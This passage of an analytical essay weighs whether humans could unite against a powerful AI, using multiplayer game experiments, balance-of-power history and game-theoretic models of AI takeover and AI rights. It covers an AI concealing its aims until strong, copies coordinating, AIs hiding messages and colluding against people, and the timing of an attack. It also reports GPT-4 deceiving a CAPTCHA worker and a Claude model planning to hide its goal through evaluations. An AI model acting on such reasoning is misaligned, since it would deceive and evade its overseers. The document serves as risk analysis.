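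Patel's games also contain the kind of teamwork that the models in So Long Sucker lacked. In one game, copies of Astra made up the evil team. One member suggested being denounced by the team's leader, who was posing as an investigator. The good players executed that member, confirmed that it had been evil, and from then on trusted the leader more than any other player. The leader won. However, under the rules of this game, the evil players knew who their partners were and could not change sides.

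It is less clear whether current models would find partners for themselves. In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) had eleven models play 30 rounds of a last-one-standing fight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept inviting the others to team up and telling them where it was, while Grok 4.1 Fast won 43 percent of the rounds. *Agent Island* (2026), another contest among many models, leaves for later work the question of whether they form collaborating groups.

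None of these experiments puts an AI far above human level against several people who know it is an AI and are free to unite against it. In *Cooperate to Compete* and So Long Sucker, each person played only with AIs and so had no other human to ally with. The software for such a test more or less exists. Researchers could seat three people with one of the strongest models of late 2026 in *Cooperate to Compete*, tell them in half the games which player is the AI, and compare how often it wins. If the model won 45 percent of the games in which people were not told and 25 percent, an equal share among four players, of those in which they were, about 85 games of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 170 games is roughly twice as many as O'Neill and colleagues ran with people.

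## What states want, and whether they unite against the strongest

Only one player can win So Long Sucker or *Cooperate to Compete*, so every alliance in them has to end. States can share success, so France can become safer and richer without Germany losing anything. Allies against a powerful AI would therefore have less reason to plan for a fight among themselves afterwards. But contented states also have less reason to start a fight with anyone, including an AI that seems satisfied with what it has.

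Rosen points out in *Diplomacy and International Relations Theory* that Diplomacy has no "status quo powers", because nobody can win by keeping things as they are. Even players who expect a draw have a reason to keep fighting, because under the scoring system Rosen describes, the players in a draw divide seven points equally. Four players would get 1.75 points each, but if three of them eliminated the fourth, they would get 2.33 each. Allies who have just stopped a leader therefore gain by turning on their weakest member.

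The same system can make it sensible to help the leader win. Scholars of international relations call this bandwagoning, meaning that states join the strongest power, whereas balancing means that they ally against it. A player who survives until someone else wins gets one point, and a player who is eliminated gets half a point. Suppose that a player who fights the leader has a probability $p$ of reaching a four-way draw and otherwise faces elimination. Fighting is better than helping if

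$$1.75p + 0.5(1-p) > 1, \quad\text{that is, if } p > 0.4.$$

If surviving under the winner were worth 1.5 points instead of one, the player would need an 80 percent chance of a draw to justify fighting. If it were worth no more than elimination, fighting would make sense at any odds. People's resistance to an AI would likewise depend on how they expected to live under it. An AI could reduce that resistance without becoming stronger, by convincing people they would be comfortable.

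### Diplomacy without a winner

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the players' goal in Diplomacy. After each winter, a player receives one point for every supply centre it holds beyond the number of its military units, so a player with six centres and two units gets four points. The game ends after a fixed number of years without a winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

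Keeping armies now means earning fewer points, but a player without any invites attack. Mukobi and colleagues proved that general disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium on a simplified map with at least six players, where each has a home centre and an unclaimed one next door. Each player takes the neighbouring centre, disbands its units in an agreed winter, and then collects two points a year. If anyone rearms, the others take that player's centres. Everyone does better by disarming early, but this works only if the others can organise the punishment.

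A single disarmament date doesn't work, because if everyone disarms two years before the end, a cheat can seize enough undefended centres before the others have time to retaliate. The proof also covers only one cheat at a time, so it doesn't show that the peace would survive several players breaking it together. Disarmament also doesn't settle how the centres are divided. When two players border the same unclaimed centre, there is one peaceful equilibrium in which the first takes it and another in which the second does, and they may fight over which to follow.

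Mukobi and colleagues then had language models play on the full map, with seven copies of the same model in each ten-year game. They measured cooperation by the geometric mean of the players' points, which is zero if any player gets nothing. GPT-4 did best, and both it and Claude 2.0 beat players who moved at random. Many of the other models did no better than random. Models took far fewer centres from each other in the new version than in the standard game.

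The rules changed the incentives both to conquer and to keep an army, and players with fewer units have less to attack with, so the fall in conquest is the combined effect of both changes. The result also comes from only five games per condition, played by models that are now three years old. Still, the map and the way units fight were the same in both versions, so a tendency to attack neighbours in Diplomacy is partly a product of its scoring.

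Peaceful players were easy to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues replaced one player with an exploiter that behaved like GPT-4 until the others had ten or fewer units in total or three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained for conquest in standard Diplomacy. Once it held more than ten centres, or two years remained, it disarmed again and collected its points. A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The models, which the researchers called "extremely dovish and credulous", neglected their defences, disarmed beside openly hostile neighbours and failed to organise a joint response.

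The exploiter succeeded by looking harmless until its neighbours had disarmed, and someone who expects AI takeover can cite that result. Real governments seldom disband their armies just because their neighbours have promised to do the same, so the experiment is better evidence about how trusting the language models of 2023 were than about how trusting states are. The more general lesson is that players who value peace for its own sake make better partners and also have more to lose by reacting to a false alarm.

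### How a gift to a rival can stop a war

States that only want more resources can also reach a stable peace. Niou and Ordeshook's *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* studies how, using a simple model. Each state has some amount of a resource and wants more of it, and the same resource measures its strength in war. Any side with more than half of the total can defeat the rest and take everything they have.

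Suppose state A has 120 units, B has 100 and C has 80. No state has more than half of the 300 units, but any two together do, so any pair can destroy the third. Unlike the 100 dollars that Ann, Ben and Carl divided by vote, these units also give a state power, so each attacker has to worry about what its partner will do with the units it captures.

Suppose A and B threaten C and have 80 units to divide. If A takes more than 30, it will have over half of the total and can destroy B next. If B takes more than 50, it can destroy A. The only division safe for both gives A 30 and B 50, leaving each with 150.

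C can prevent this by giving A 30 units before the attack. A then has the 150 units it could have gained from the war, without fighting. C keeps 50 units instead of losing all 80. B gets nothing and can't do anything about it, because B and C together have exactly as much as A.

No further attack makes sense. A can't defeat the other two together, and they can't defeat A. A and B could still attack C, but B would have to insist on keeping all the spoils, since even one more unit would give A a majority, so A would gain nothing by helping. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) analyse this kind of stability, in which every state can hold on to its resources, in *Resource stability and the balance of power*. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, calls such a system "frozen" and contrasts it with a looser kind of stability, in which resources may change hands but every state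 can still guarantee its survival.

The same reasoning works whichever state is in danger, though the price varies.

| State in danger | Cheapest state to pay | Payment | Resulting holdings (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 30 | 150, 100, 50 |
| B | A | 30 | 150, 70, 80 |
| A | B | 50 | 70, 150, 80 |

The strongest state, A, needs the fewest extra resources to reach half of the total, so the weaker two both turn to it for protection. An observer who saw C give resources to A would probably call it bandwagoning, but the transfer also limits A. Someone who saw governments give resources to a powerful AI could not tell from that alone whether they had given up or had secured protection against each other.

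The protection depends on exact measurement. If C gives A 31 units by mistake, A has 151 and can take everything. Real governments can't estimate power to within one part in 300, and they don't know beforehand how a war will go. A strong advantage for defenders would make small errors less dangerous, because a slight majority would no longer be enough for conquest.

### When balancing comes too late

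C's gift also has to keep C safe as the states grow. If A grows by 2 percent while B and C stand still, A has 153 units against their combined 150, and the gift has helped make A strong enough to destroy C. C could protect itself only if A could guarantee not to use its later strength, and nobody in the model can enforce such a guarantee.

A newcomer that starts small but grows quickly poses a different problem. Suppose it begins with 10 units and doubles them every round, while A, B and C stay at 120, 100 and 80.

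| Round | Newcomer's units | Share of all resources | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3% | any state alone |
| 1 | 20 | 6% | any state alone |
| 2 | 40 | 12% | any state alone |
| 3 | 80 | 21% | A or B alone |
| 4 | 160 | 35% | any two states together |
| 5 | 320 | 52% | nobody |

The newcomer goes from matching the weakest state to outweighing all three combined in two rounds. If the states need time to agree and prepare, they have to begin even earlier. An alliance with total resources $S$ that takes $d$ rounds to get ready must start while the newcomer's holdings $a$ satisfy

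$$a(1+g)^d < S,$$

where $g$ is the newcomer's growth rate per round. Here $S$ is 300 and $g$ is 1, so an alliance that takes two rounds has to begin while the newcomer has fewer than 75 units. The last chance is round 2, when it has 40. At that point A is three times as strong, and states that follow a rule of uniting against the strongest would be uniting against A.

If the newcomer grew by 10 percent a round instead of doubling, the states would have far more time. It would need 36 rounds to outweigh all three, and an alliance that took two rounds to prepare could wait until the newcomer had almost 248 units, twice as many as A. If the states grow too, the time they have depends on how much faster the newcomer grows. The disagreement about AI takeover is partly about these two speeds, and a game with fixed resources can't inform it. In the doubling example, acting while the states' lead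 is still large, as titotal's argument requires, means acting against a newcomer that still looks weak.

Diplomacy players often unite against the leader too late, even though they can all see the board. Rosen thinks outright victories usually happen because the other players pursue short-term gains and stay allied with the eventual winner for too long.

### The leading power on land and at sea

History also provides evidence on whether states unite against the strongest. Levy and Thompson (2002) wrote in *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000* that scholars had rarely if ever tested the idea systematically. They studied about five centuries and found that great powers in Europe regularly allied against a land power that came close to dominating the continent, but not against weaker leading land powers (*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*,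 2007). So even in Europe, the region that fits the theory best, being the strongest was not enough to provoke an alliance.

The wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France show how slowly balancing can work. France's enemies needed more than 20 years and a series of alliances to defeat it. Prussia made peace in 1795, Russia became an ally of France in 1807, and both Austria and Prussia supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. All three joined the alliance that finally defeated him. They could recover from their earlier failures because France never conquered Britain or Russia. In the doubling example, states that failed to stop the newcomer would not get a second chance.

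*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) found that states were much less likely to balance against the leading sea power than against a leading land power. As naval power became more concentrated, alliances against the leader became rarer and smaller. States allied with the leader more often than against it, and in larger groups.

Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers, so other states find them less threatening. They think balance-of-power theory applies to Europe and perhaps to some other continents, but not to the global system of sea power. They therefore aren't surprised that no alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War, when its power was unprecedented, although this puzzled many scholars.

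An AI that sold useful services and had no army would look more like a sea power than like Napoleonic France. On this evidence, its strength might attract partners, which partly supports the view of someone who expects a takeover. But states risked less by allying with a sea power than with an equally strong land power next door, because a navy can control trade but cannot easily occupy a large country. An AI that had gained its position through trade might not have that limitation. If it began seizing territory or infrastructure, the European record would become the better guide, as long as states still had time to respond.

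### Balancing outside modern Europe

Europe's history could be unusual. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined other state systems over more than 2,000 years and concluded that the evidence contradicts any theory in which such systems tend towards balance. The eight case studies behind this conclusion, published in *Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), come from the ancient Middle East, Greece, Rome, India, China, the Americas and East Asia. Eight cases from such different systems are too few to show how often balancing fails, but they are enough to show that balancing isn't a law.

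Ancient China is the most drastic case. Seven large states competed for power in the third century BCE, and Qin's rivals repeatedly allied against it. One of these alliances defeated Qin's army in 247 BCE, but Qin broke up others with bribes and separate deals. Between 230 and 221 BCE, it conquered all six rivals one after another, even though they had been able to see for decades that it was the most dangerous state. Victoria Hui's chapter *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007) covers the case.

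One reason for such failures is that each state would rather leave the work to others. Suppose that stopping a leader is worth 100 to each of three states, that any two of them can do it, and that fighting costs each participant 30. A state's decision makes a difference only if exactly one of the other two joins. If each of them joins with probability $p$, independently of the other, the state should join if

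$$100 \times 2p(1-p) > 30,$$

which holds when $p$ is between about 18 and 82 percent. Below that range, the attempt will probably fail anyway. Above it, the others will probably succeed without help. If all three states end up joining with a probability of 82 percent, the leader still escapes about one time in eleven.

Higher stakes reduce this problem. If fighting lowers a state's payoff by only 5, joining is worthwhile for any $p$ between about 3 and 97 percent. If each of the three states joins with a probability of 97 percent, the leader almost never escapes. A sceptic about takeover can fairly argue that an AI threatening everyone's survival would give states a much stronger reason to contribute than most historical conquerors did. But this applies only once states agree that the threat is that serious.

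States have often been unsure whom to fear. Frendem (2016), in an Oxford thesis on great-power politics, argues that they fear their neighbours as well as potential conquerors of the whole system, and that this affects which side they take. Around 200 BCE, Rhodes, Pergamum and Athens feared nearby Macedon and asked distant Rome for help. Rome defeated Macedon, and by 146 BCE it controlled Greece. The Greeks had balanced against a powerful neighbour, in line with the theory, but this brought in a much more dangerous power.

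This seems to be the closest historical parallel to the worry that two rival governments that fear each other may each rely on a powerful AI for defence. Each would be balancing against the other while becoming more dependent on a third party.

### How balance-of-power theorists reply

In *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (2009), a comment in the same journal, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni questioned the conclusion of Wohlforth and colleagues. Defenders of the theory can also limit it, as Levy and Thompson do, to continental systems in which several great powers can threaten each other's territory. That makes the theory fit the evidence better but makes it less useful for predicting how states would respond to an AI, which may not resemble a continental land power.

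Another defence is that counting only alliances misses part of balancing. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, distinguishes external balancing, in which states form alliances, from internal balancing, in which they build up their own strength. Governments worried about an AI could build up their strength without a treaty, by improving their computer security, keeping control of electricity and factories, or building competing AI systems. However, Qin's rivals also armed themselves heavily and still lost.

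Defenders of balance-of-power theory can also separate what states attempt from what they achieve. States may feel pressure to balance and act on it, yet fail because their allies desert them or the strongest state grows too fast. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post about a review of four books, accepts that a weak version of the theory might survive this way. The post argues that stronger versions cannot survive the evidence, and questions whether the weak one belongs only to balance-of-power theorists, since rival schools also treat relative power as important.

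The weak version is still useful for predictions about AI because it gives a reason to expect that at least some states would resist a power that openly threatened all of them, though enough of them might not do so in time.

A game in which everyone attacks the leader therefore overstates human unity. The united front that titotal imagines has few precedents, and Napoleon's enemies needed two decades to come close. A game without alliances understates human unity, since the professionals who faced Pluribus could not have formed even the temporary partnerships that Prussia and Russia formed against France. To match the historical record, a game would have to let players join the leader as well as oppose it, do well without winning, and misjudge which of their rivals was growing fastest.

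## How an AI differs from one more player at the table

Even a game that matched the historical record would treat an AI as one more state. Unlike a state, an AI has no territory of its own and can run copies of itself inside its rivals' ministries. It also differs in other ways that no standard game includes. Some of these differences favour people and some favour the AI.

### An AI depends on people

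Every player in Diplomacy starts with home centres and an army, but an AI starts with nothing of its own and runs on a company's chips, in buildings that people power, cool and repair. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that the law treats an AI system as its developer's property. The developer may copy, change or delete it at will, and the police and courts would probably take the developer's side if the system resisted.

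An AI that defeated people before machines could run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working, so an early takeover is less likely than a game between equal players would suggest. titotal adds that all AIs share this weakness, and that people might survive switching everything off because they lived without electricity for thousands of years.

The best reply is that people depend on the same machines. Water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries need electricity, and many of them need the internet. Michael Vermeer argues in a 2025 RAND report, which Salib and Goldstein cite, that stopping a rogue AI might require a global internet shutdown. No government would do that lightly on a suspicion. An AI would also depend less on people if companies built robots to maintain data centres, which they have commercial reasons to do. So dependence gives an AI a reason to wait, but not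 necessarily to give up.

### People may not know whom to oppose

A coalition needs a known opponent, such as the leader on a Diplomacy board. An AI could hide its aims, act through people who don't know whom they are working for, or do nothing suspicious until it was strong. This makes takeover more likely than it would seem from games with a visible leader.

Language models can already do some of this. Before GPT-4's release, testers had it hire a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind. Anthropic later trained a version of Claude to be misaligned, with goals its developers didn't want. That model reasoned that it should hide its true goal until it had passed its evaluations. Researchers set up both situations, so they show that models can deceive people but not how often they would do it unprompted. Salib and Goldstein, who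 recount both cases, also cite Anthropic's March 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence that Claude knows it is an AI, which a model would need to know to plan around its own shutdown.

Better tests would help, but false alarms would still make it hard to organise an alliance. Suppose that one deployed system in 1,000 is plotting against people, and that a test catches 90 percent of the plotters but also flags 1 percent of the harmless systems. The chance that a flagged system is really plotting is then

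$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8\%.$$

Governments would face about eleven false alarms for every real one, and anyone who profited from a flagged system could fairly say it was probably harmless.

Secrecy has drawbacks for the AI too. If it needs 50 people who know what it is doing, and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it in any year, its chance of staying hidden for a year is $0.98^{50} \approx 36$ percent. It could use people who don't know the plan, but it could not rely on them for tasks that would reveal it.

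### One model on several sides

Karnofsky's claim that AIs could defeat humanity relies on copies working together, which the five copies of Pluribus could not do. If copies of one model served two rival governments and worked together, they would be one party with access to both, and balancing between the two governments would protect neither. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that copies with shared goals and the ability to coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. They want AIs to have some legal rights but would deny them the right to copy themselves.

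This danger is greater if only a few companies make the best models. Salib and Goldstein name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leaders in the race to human-level AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) attribute such concentration to the best researchers' desire to work with each other and the enormous computing power that leading models need. Even OpenAI and Anthropic had partnered with much larger companies, OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Alphabet and Amazon. Competing companies and allied governments are therefore likely to use the same few models. The United States and China are less likely to, because each has its own developers.

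Copies of the same AI don't automatically cooperate, however. Three copies of Gemini failed to unite against a person in So Long Sucker, but each copy was told to win for itself, so the result is weak evidence about copies working toward the same outcome.

Copying also gives people an advantage, because investigators can learn something about all the copies by studying one. If each of 500 copies had a 1 percent chance of giving itself away, independently of the rest, the chance that none did would be $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1 percent. But identical copies might avoid the same mistakes, so the real chance that they all stay hidden could be much higher.

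### Would AIs with different aims ally against people?

If several AIs had different aims, people might hope to play them off against each other, for example by rewarding an AI for reporting a rival's plot.

Those who doubt this hope argue that rivals often cooperate at the expense of someone weaker. European powers that fought one another could still negotiate constantly, and they divided up territory in Africa without consulting the people who lived there. AIs could exchange thousands of proposals in the time a person takes to read one, and they could hide messages in ordinary text. More speculatively, AIs could prove their intentions by showing each other their code, or reason so similarly that each could predict the other without any messages.

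The AIs could also gain from a deal with each other. Suppose two equally strong AIs could together take resources worth 100 from people, and that fighting over them afterwards would destroy 20. Each would expect 40 from the fight, so both would do better with any split that gave each of them more than 40. But each would have to trust the other to keep to the split once people were out of the way.

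titotal thinks that such alliances would soon collapse. He assumes for the sake of argument that each AI wants to use the entire world for a goal of its own, such as making paperclips. Any AI with a different goal is then as dangerous to it as people are. That includes its own next version, if the developers have adjusted the goal, because they will shut down the old version and give the new one better data. An AI that waits until it is stronger therefore also gives its rivals time to multiply.

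His model of this dilemma divides one quantity by another:

$$S(t) = \frac{P(t)}{N(t)}.$$

$P(t)$ is the AI's chance of defeating humanity if it attacks at time $t$, and $N(t)$ is the number of AIs that would then fight each other for control, adjusted for their strength. Each has an equal chance of winning that fight, and $S(t)$ is the attacking AI's overall chance of ending up with everything. titotal starts $P$ at 1 percent and lets both $P$ and $N$ grow exponentially. The table shows what happens if $P$ doubles every year, up to 100 percent, while $N$ starts at one and grows by half each year. The last column swaps the two growth rates.

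| Years the AI waits | Chance of defeating people | AIs in the final fight | Overall chance | Overall chance with growth rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 16% | 5.1 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6 | 64% | 11.4 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 7 | 100% | 17.1 | 5.9% | 0.13% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

With the first pair of growth rates, the AI should wait seven years and attack when it is certain to defeat people. With the rates swapped, waiting only lowers its chances, so it should attack at once despite a 99 percent chance of failure. titotal finds the second case more likely because he thinks that taking over the world is very hard and that early AIs will be badly flawed. He therefore expects a slow takeover to involve many failed attacks. These would warn people but could also kill many of them. He also expects AIs to expose one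 another to win people's trust, and to gang up on whichever came closest to winning.

The results in the table depend heavily on two growth rates that nobody has measured. The model also leaves out any gain from AIs working together. After four years in the first case, an AI acting alone has an overall chance of 3.2 percent. If the five AIs that exist by then could raise their joint chance of defeating people to 60 percent by working together, each would have an overall chance of about 12 percent.

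titotal considers such a pact and gives it payoffs. If two AIs both wait and grow, each has a 50 percent chance of winning in the end. If one betrays the other first, it gets 51 percent and the victim 10, and if both attack each gets 20. Betrayal is therefore better whatever the other does. But the gain from betraying a loyal partner is a single percentage point, so even a small penalty would remove the temptation. titotal replies that only another AI could impose the penalty, and it would want both of them gone. The disagreement thus comes down to whether AIs could make promises that bind them, and whether they would settle for less than everything. Neither poker nor Diplomacy can answer that, because their players can't inspect each other's code or merge.

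### Both sides can change the rules

A chess player can't invent a new piece halfway through a game, but an AI might invent a weapon or find a flaw in software that everyone had thought secure, so its present resources could be a poor guide to what it can do. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

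In the same example, Anthropic could decide who got access to the model, a power that no chess player has. Governments can also restrict the supply of chips, demand inspections or pass laws, as California did in 2025 when it required developers to test whether their models could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. A game with fixed rules leaves out these defences as well as the AI's inventions, so open rules don't by themselves favour either side.

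The player who can change things faster has an advantage. Salib and Goldstein stress that legal change is slow and costly, and unlikely to come just when people need it. An optimist can reply that people don't have to match every invention an AI makes if they control the chips it runs on. That works only while people know which system to cut off and are willing to do it.

### Offering an AI terms

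People can also try to make peace more attractive to an AI than conflict. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, analyse this option with a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", who can each attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them to have different goals. For AIs, it means permanently stopping humans from pursuing their own goals.

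| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have had 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are made up, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would give a different game.

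A right not to be deleted can solve the problem only for some payoffs. It transfers value to an AI that submits to human control. The AI must receive more than 1,000, or it would rather fight. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AI alone, and an AI that expected to be left alone would attack. With 5,000 available, people can give up 1,500 and keep 3,500. With only 3,999 available, no transfer satisfies both conditions. The AI would also have to believe that people won't take the right back later. That is especially doubtful if people expect the AI to grow stronger, since they then have a reason to strike while they still can.

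Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then trade a cancer cure, for example, for computing time that people would let it use as it liked. Unlike a transfer, a trade can leave both sides better off. If they fight, both lose the gains from future trades.

Let $T$ be what each side expects to gain from all future trade. If the other payoffs stay the same, peace is now worth $3{,}000 + T$, which beats attacking a peaceful partner if $T$ is more than 2,000. Suppose trade brings each side 100 a year, and a gain next year is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the same gain today. The condition is then

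$$\frac{100}{1-\delta} > 2{,}000, \quad\text{that is, } \delta > 0.95.$$

An AI that expected its developer to replace it within a year would care much less about later trade, unless it also expected to keep its property and go on running.

Even with enough trade, each side still does better to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein note that the game has become a stag hunt, in which players do best by cooperating but only if they trust each other to do the same. Suppose $T$ is 2,500 and the AI thinks that people will keep the peace with probability $p$. It should keep the peace too if

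$$5{,}500p > 5{,}000p + 1{,}000(1-p), \quad\text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

One objection to this model is that humanity is not one player. Salib and Goldstein reply that models of war usually treat entire states as single players, and that law gets millions of people to act on shared expectations. This is a reasonable defence within one country, but no international court can make every government honour an AI's contracts. Suppose 20 governments and companies could each start the conflict alone. For the AI to be two-thirds confident of peace, each would have to be about 98 percent likely to hold back, since $0.98^{20} \approx 2/3$.

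Their own account shows how human interests diverge. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation, so the company may attack the AI even when doing so leaves people as a whole worse off. A government that profits from trading with an AI might defend it against other governments. The payoff table leaves out AIs with human allies, although such alliances are central to the dispute about takeover.

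The model also covers only moderately powerful AIs, for which a war with people would be risky, while the takeover argument concerns AIs much more capable than people. Salib and Goldstein do argue that people and AIs could still trade after AIs became better at every task. If an hour of an AI's computing time earned \$1,000 in research, the AI would gain by paying a person \$50 for a job that would otherwise take up that hour, even if the AI could do the job better. But this shows only that trading is better for the AI than doing everything itself. A strong enough AI might gain even more by taking the resources that people use. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose would do little good once people had nothing worthwhile to sell.

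### Intelligence Rising

The role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising combines several of these features: secret projects, new technology, and rules that players can change by passing laws or signing treaties. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report what its facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. During a turn, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and chooses up to two other actions, which it describes in its own words. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens based on each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power, and often rolls dice. The teams are heading towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

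Companies nearly always raced each other when research was public. Teams usually formed blocs along national lines, and in quite a few games the trailing bloc attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In around a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly to control chip production. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. In the real world, stealing a model could put copies of the same AI on both sides of a conflict.

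These patterns fit the historical record in some ways, since the weaker bloc often opposed the leader but acted late. They are still weak evidence about the world, because the designers built some of them into the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so when companies outpaced governments in most games, this partly confirmed that the design worked. The designers also made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, although real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts.

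Another problem is that the results depend on the facilitators' rulings. If a team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator decides how hard that is, and in these games it was harder in the United States than in China. That may be realistic, but it reflects what the facilitator already believed. Three people ran the games, and all three had helped design them and later helped write the paper, where they acknowledge the resulting bias. They filled out a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and describe most patterns with words such as "often" rather than counts. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and five games took place at conferences whose participants were unusually concerned about its risks.

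Players' free choices are somewhat better evidence. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that had built the most advanced AI a chance to delay using it for safety reasons, and no team did. If the offer came up in 40 games, such players would probably delay less than about 7 percent of the time. Some teams had agreed to pause at an earlier stage, and those games tended to go better. But the game rewarded teams for reaching their goals by its last turn, and they didn't have to live in the world that followed, so they had less to lose than real governments and companies would.

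The exercise also has an important gap as a model of takeover, because nobody plays the AI. When a team deploys its AI system, the facilitator rolls dice to decide whether the system is safe, taking account of the team's earlier safety research. The AI never hides its aims, looks for human allies or bargains with another AI. The 43 games are therefore better evidence of how people might behave while competing to build a powerful AI than of whether they could stop one.
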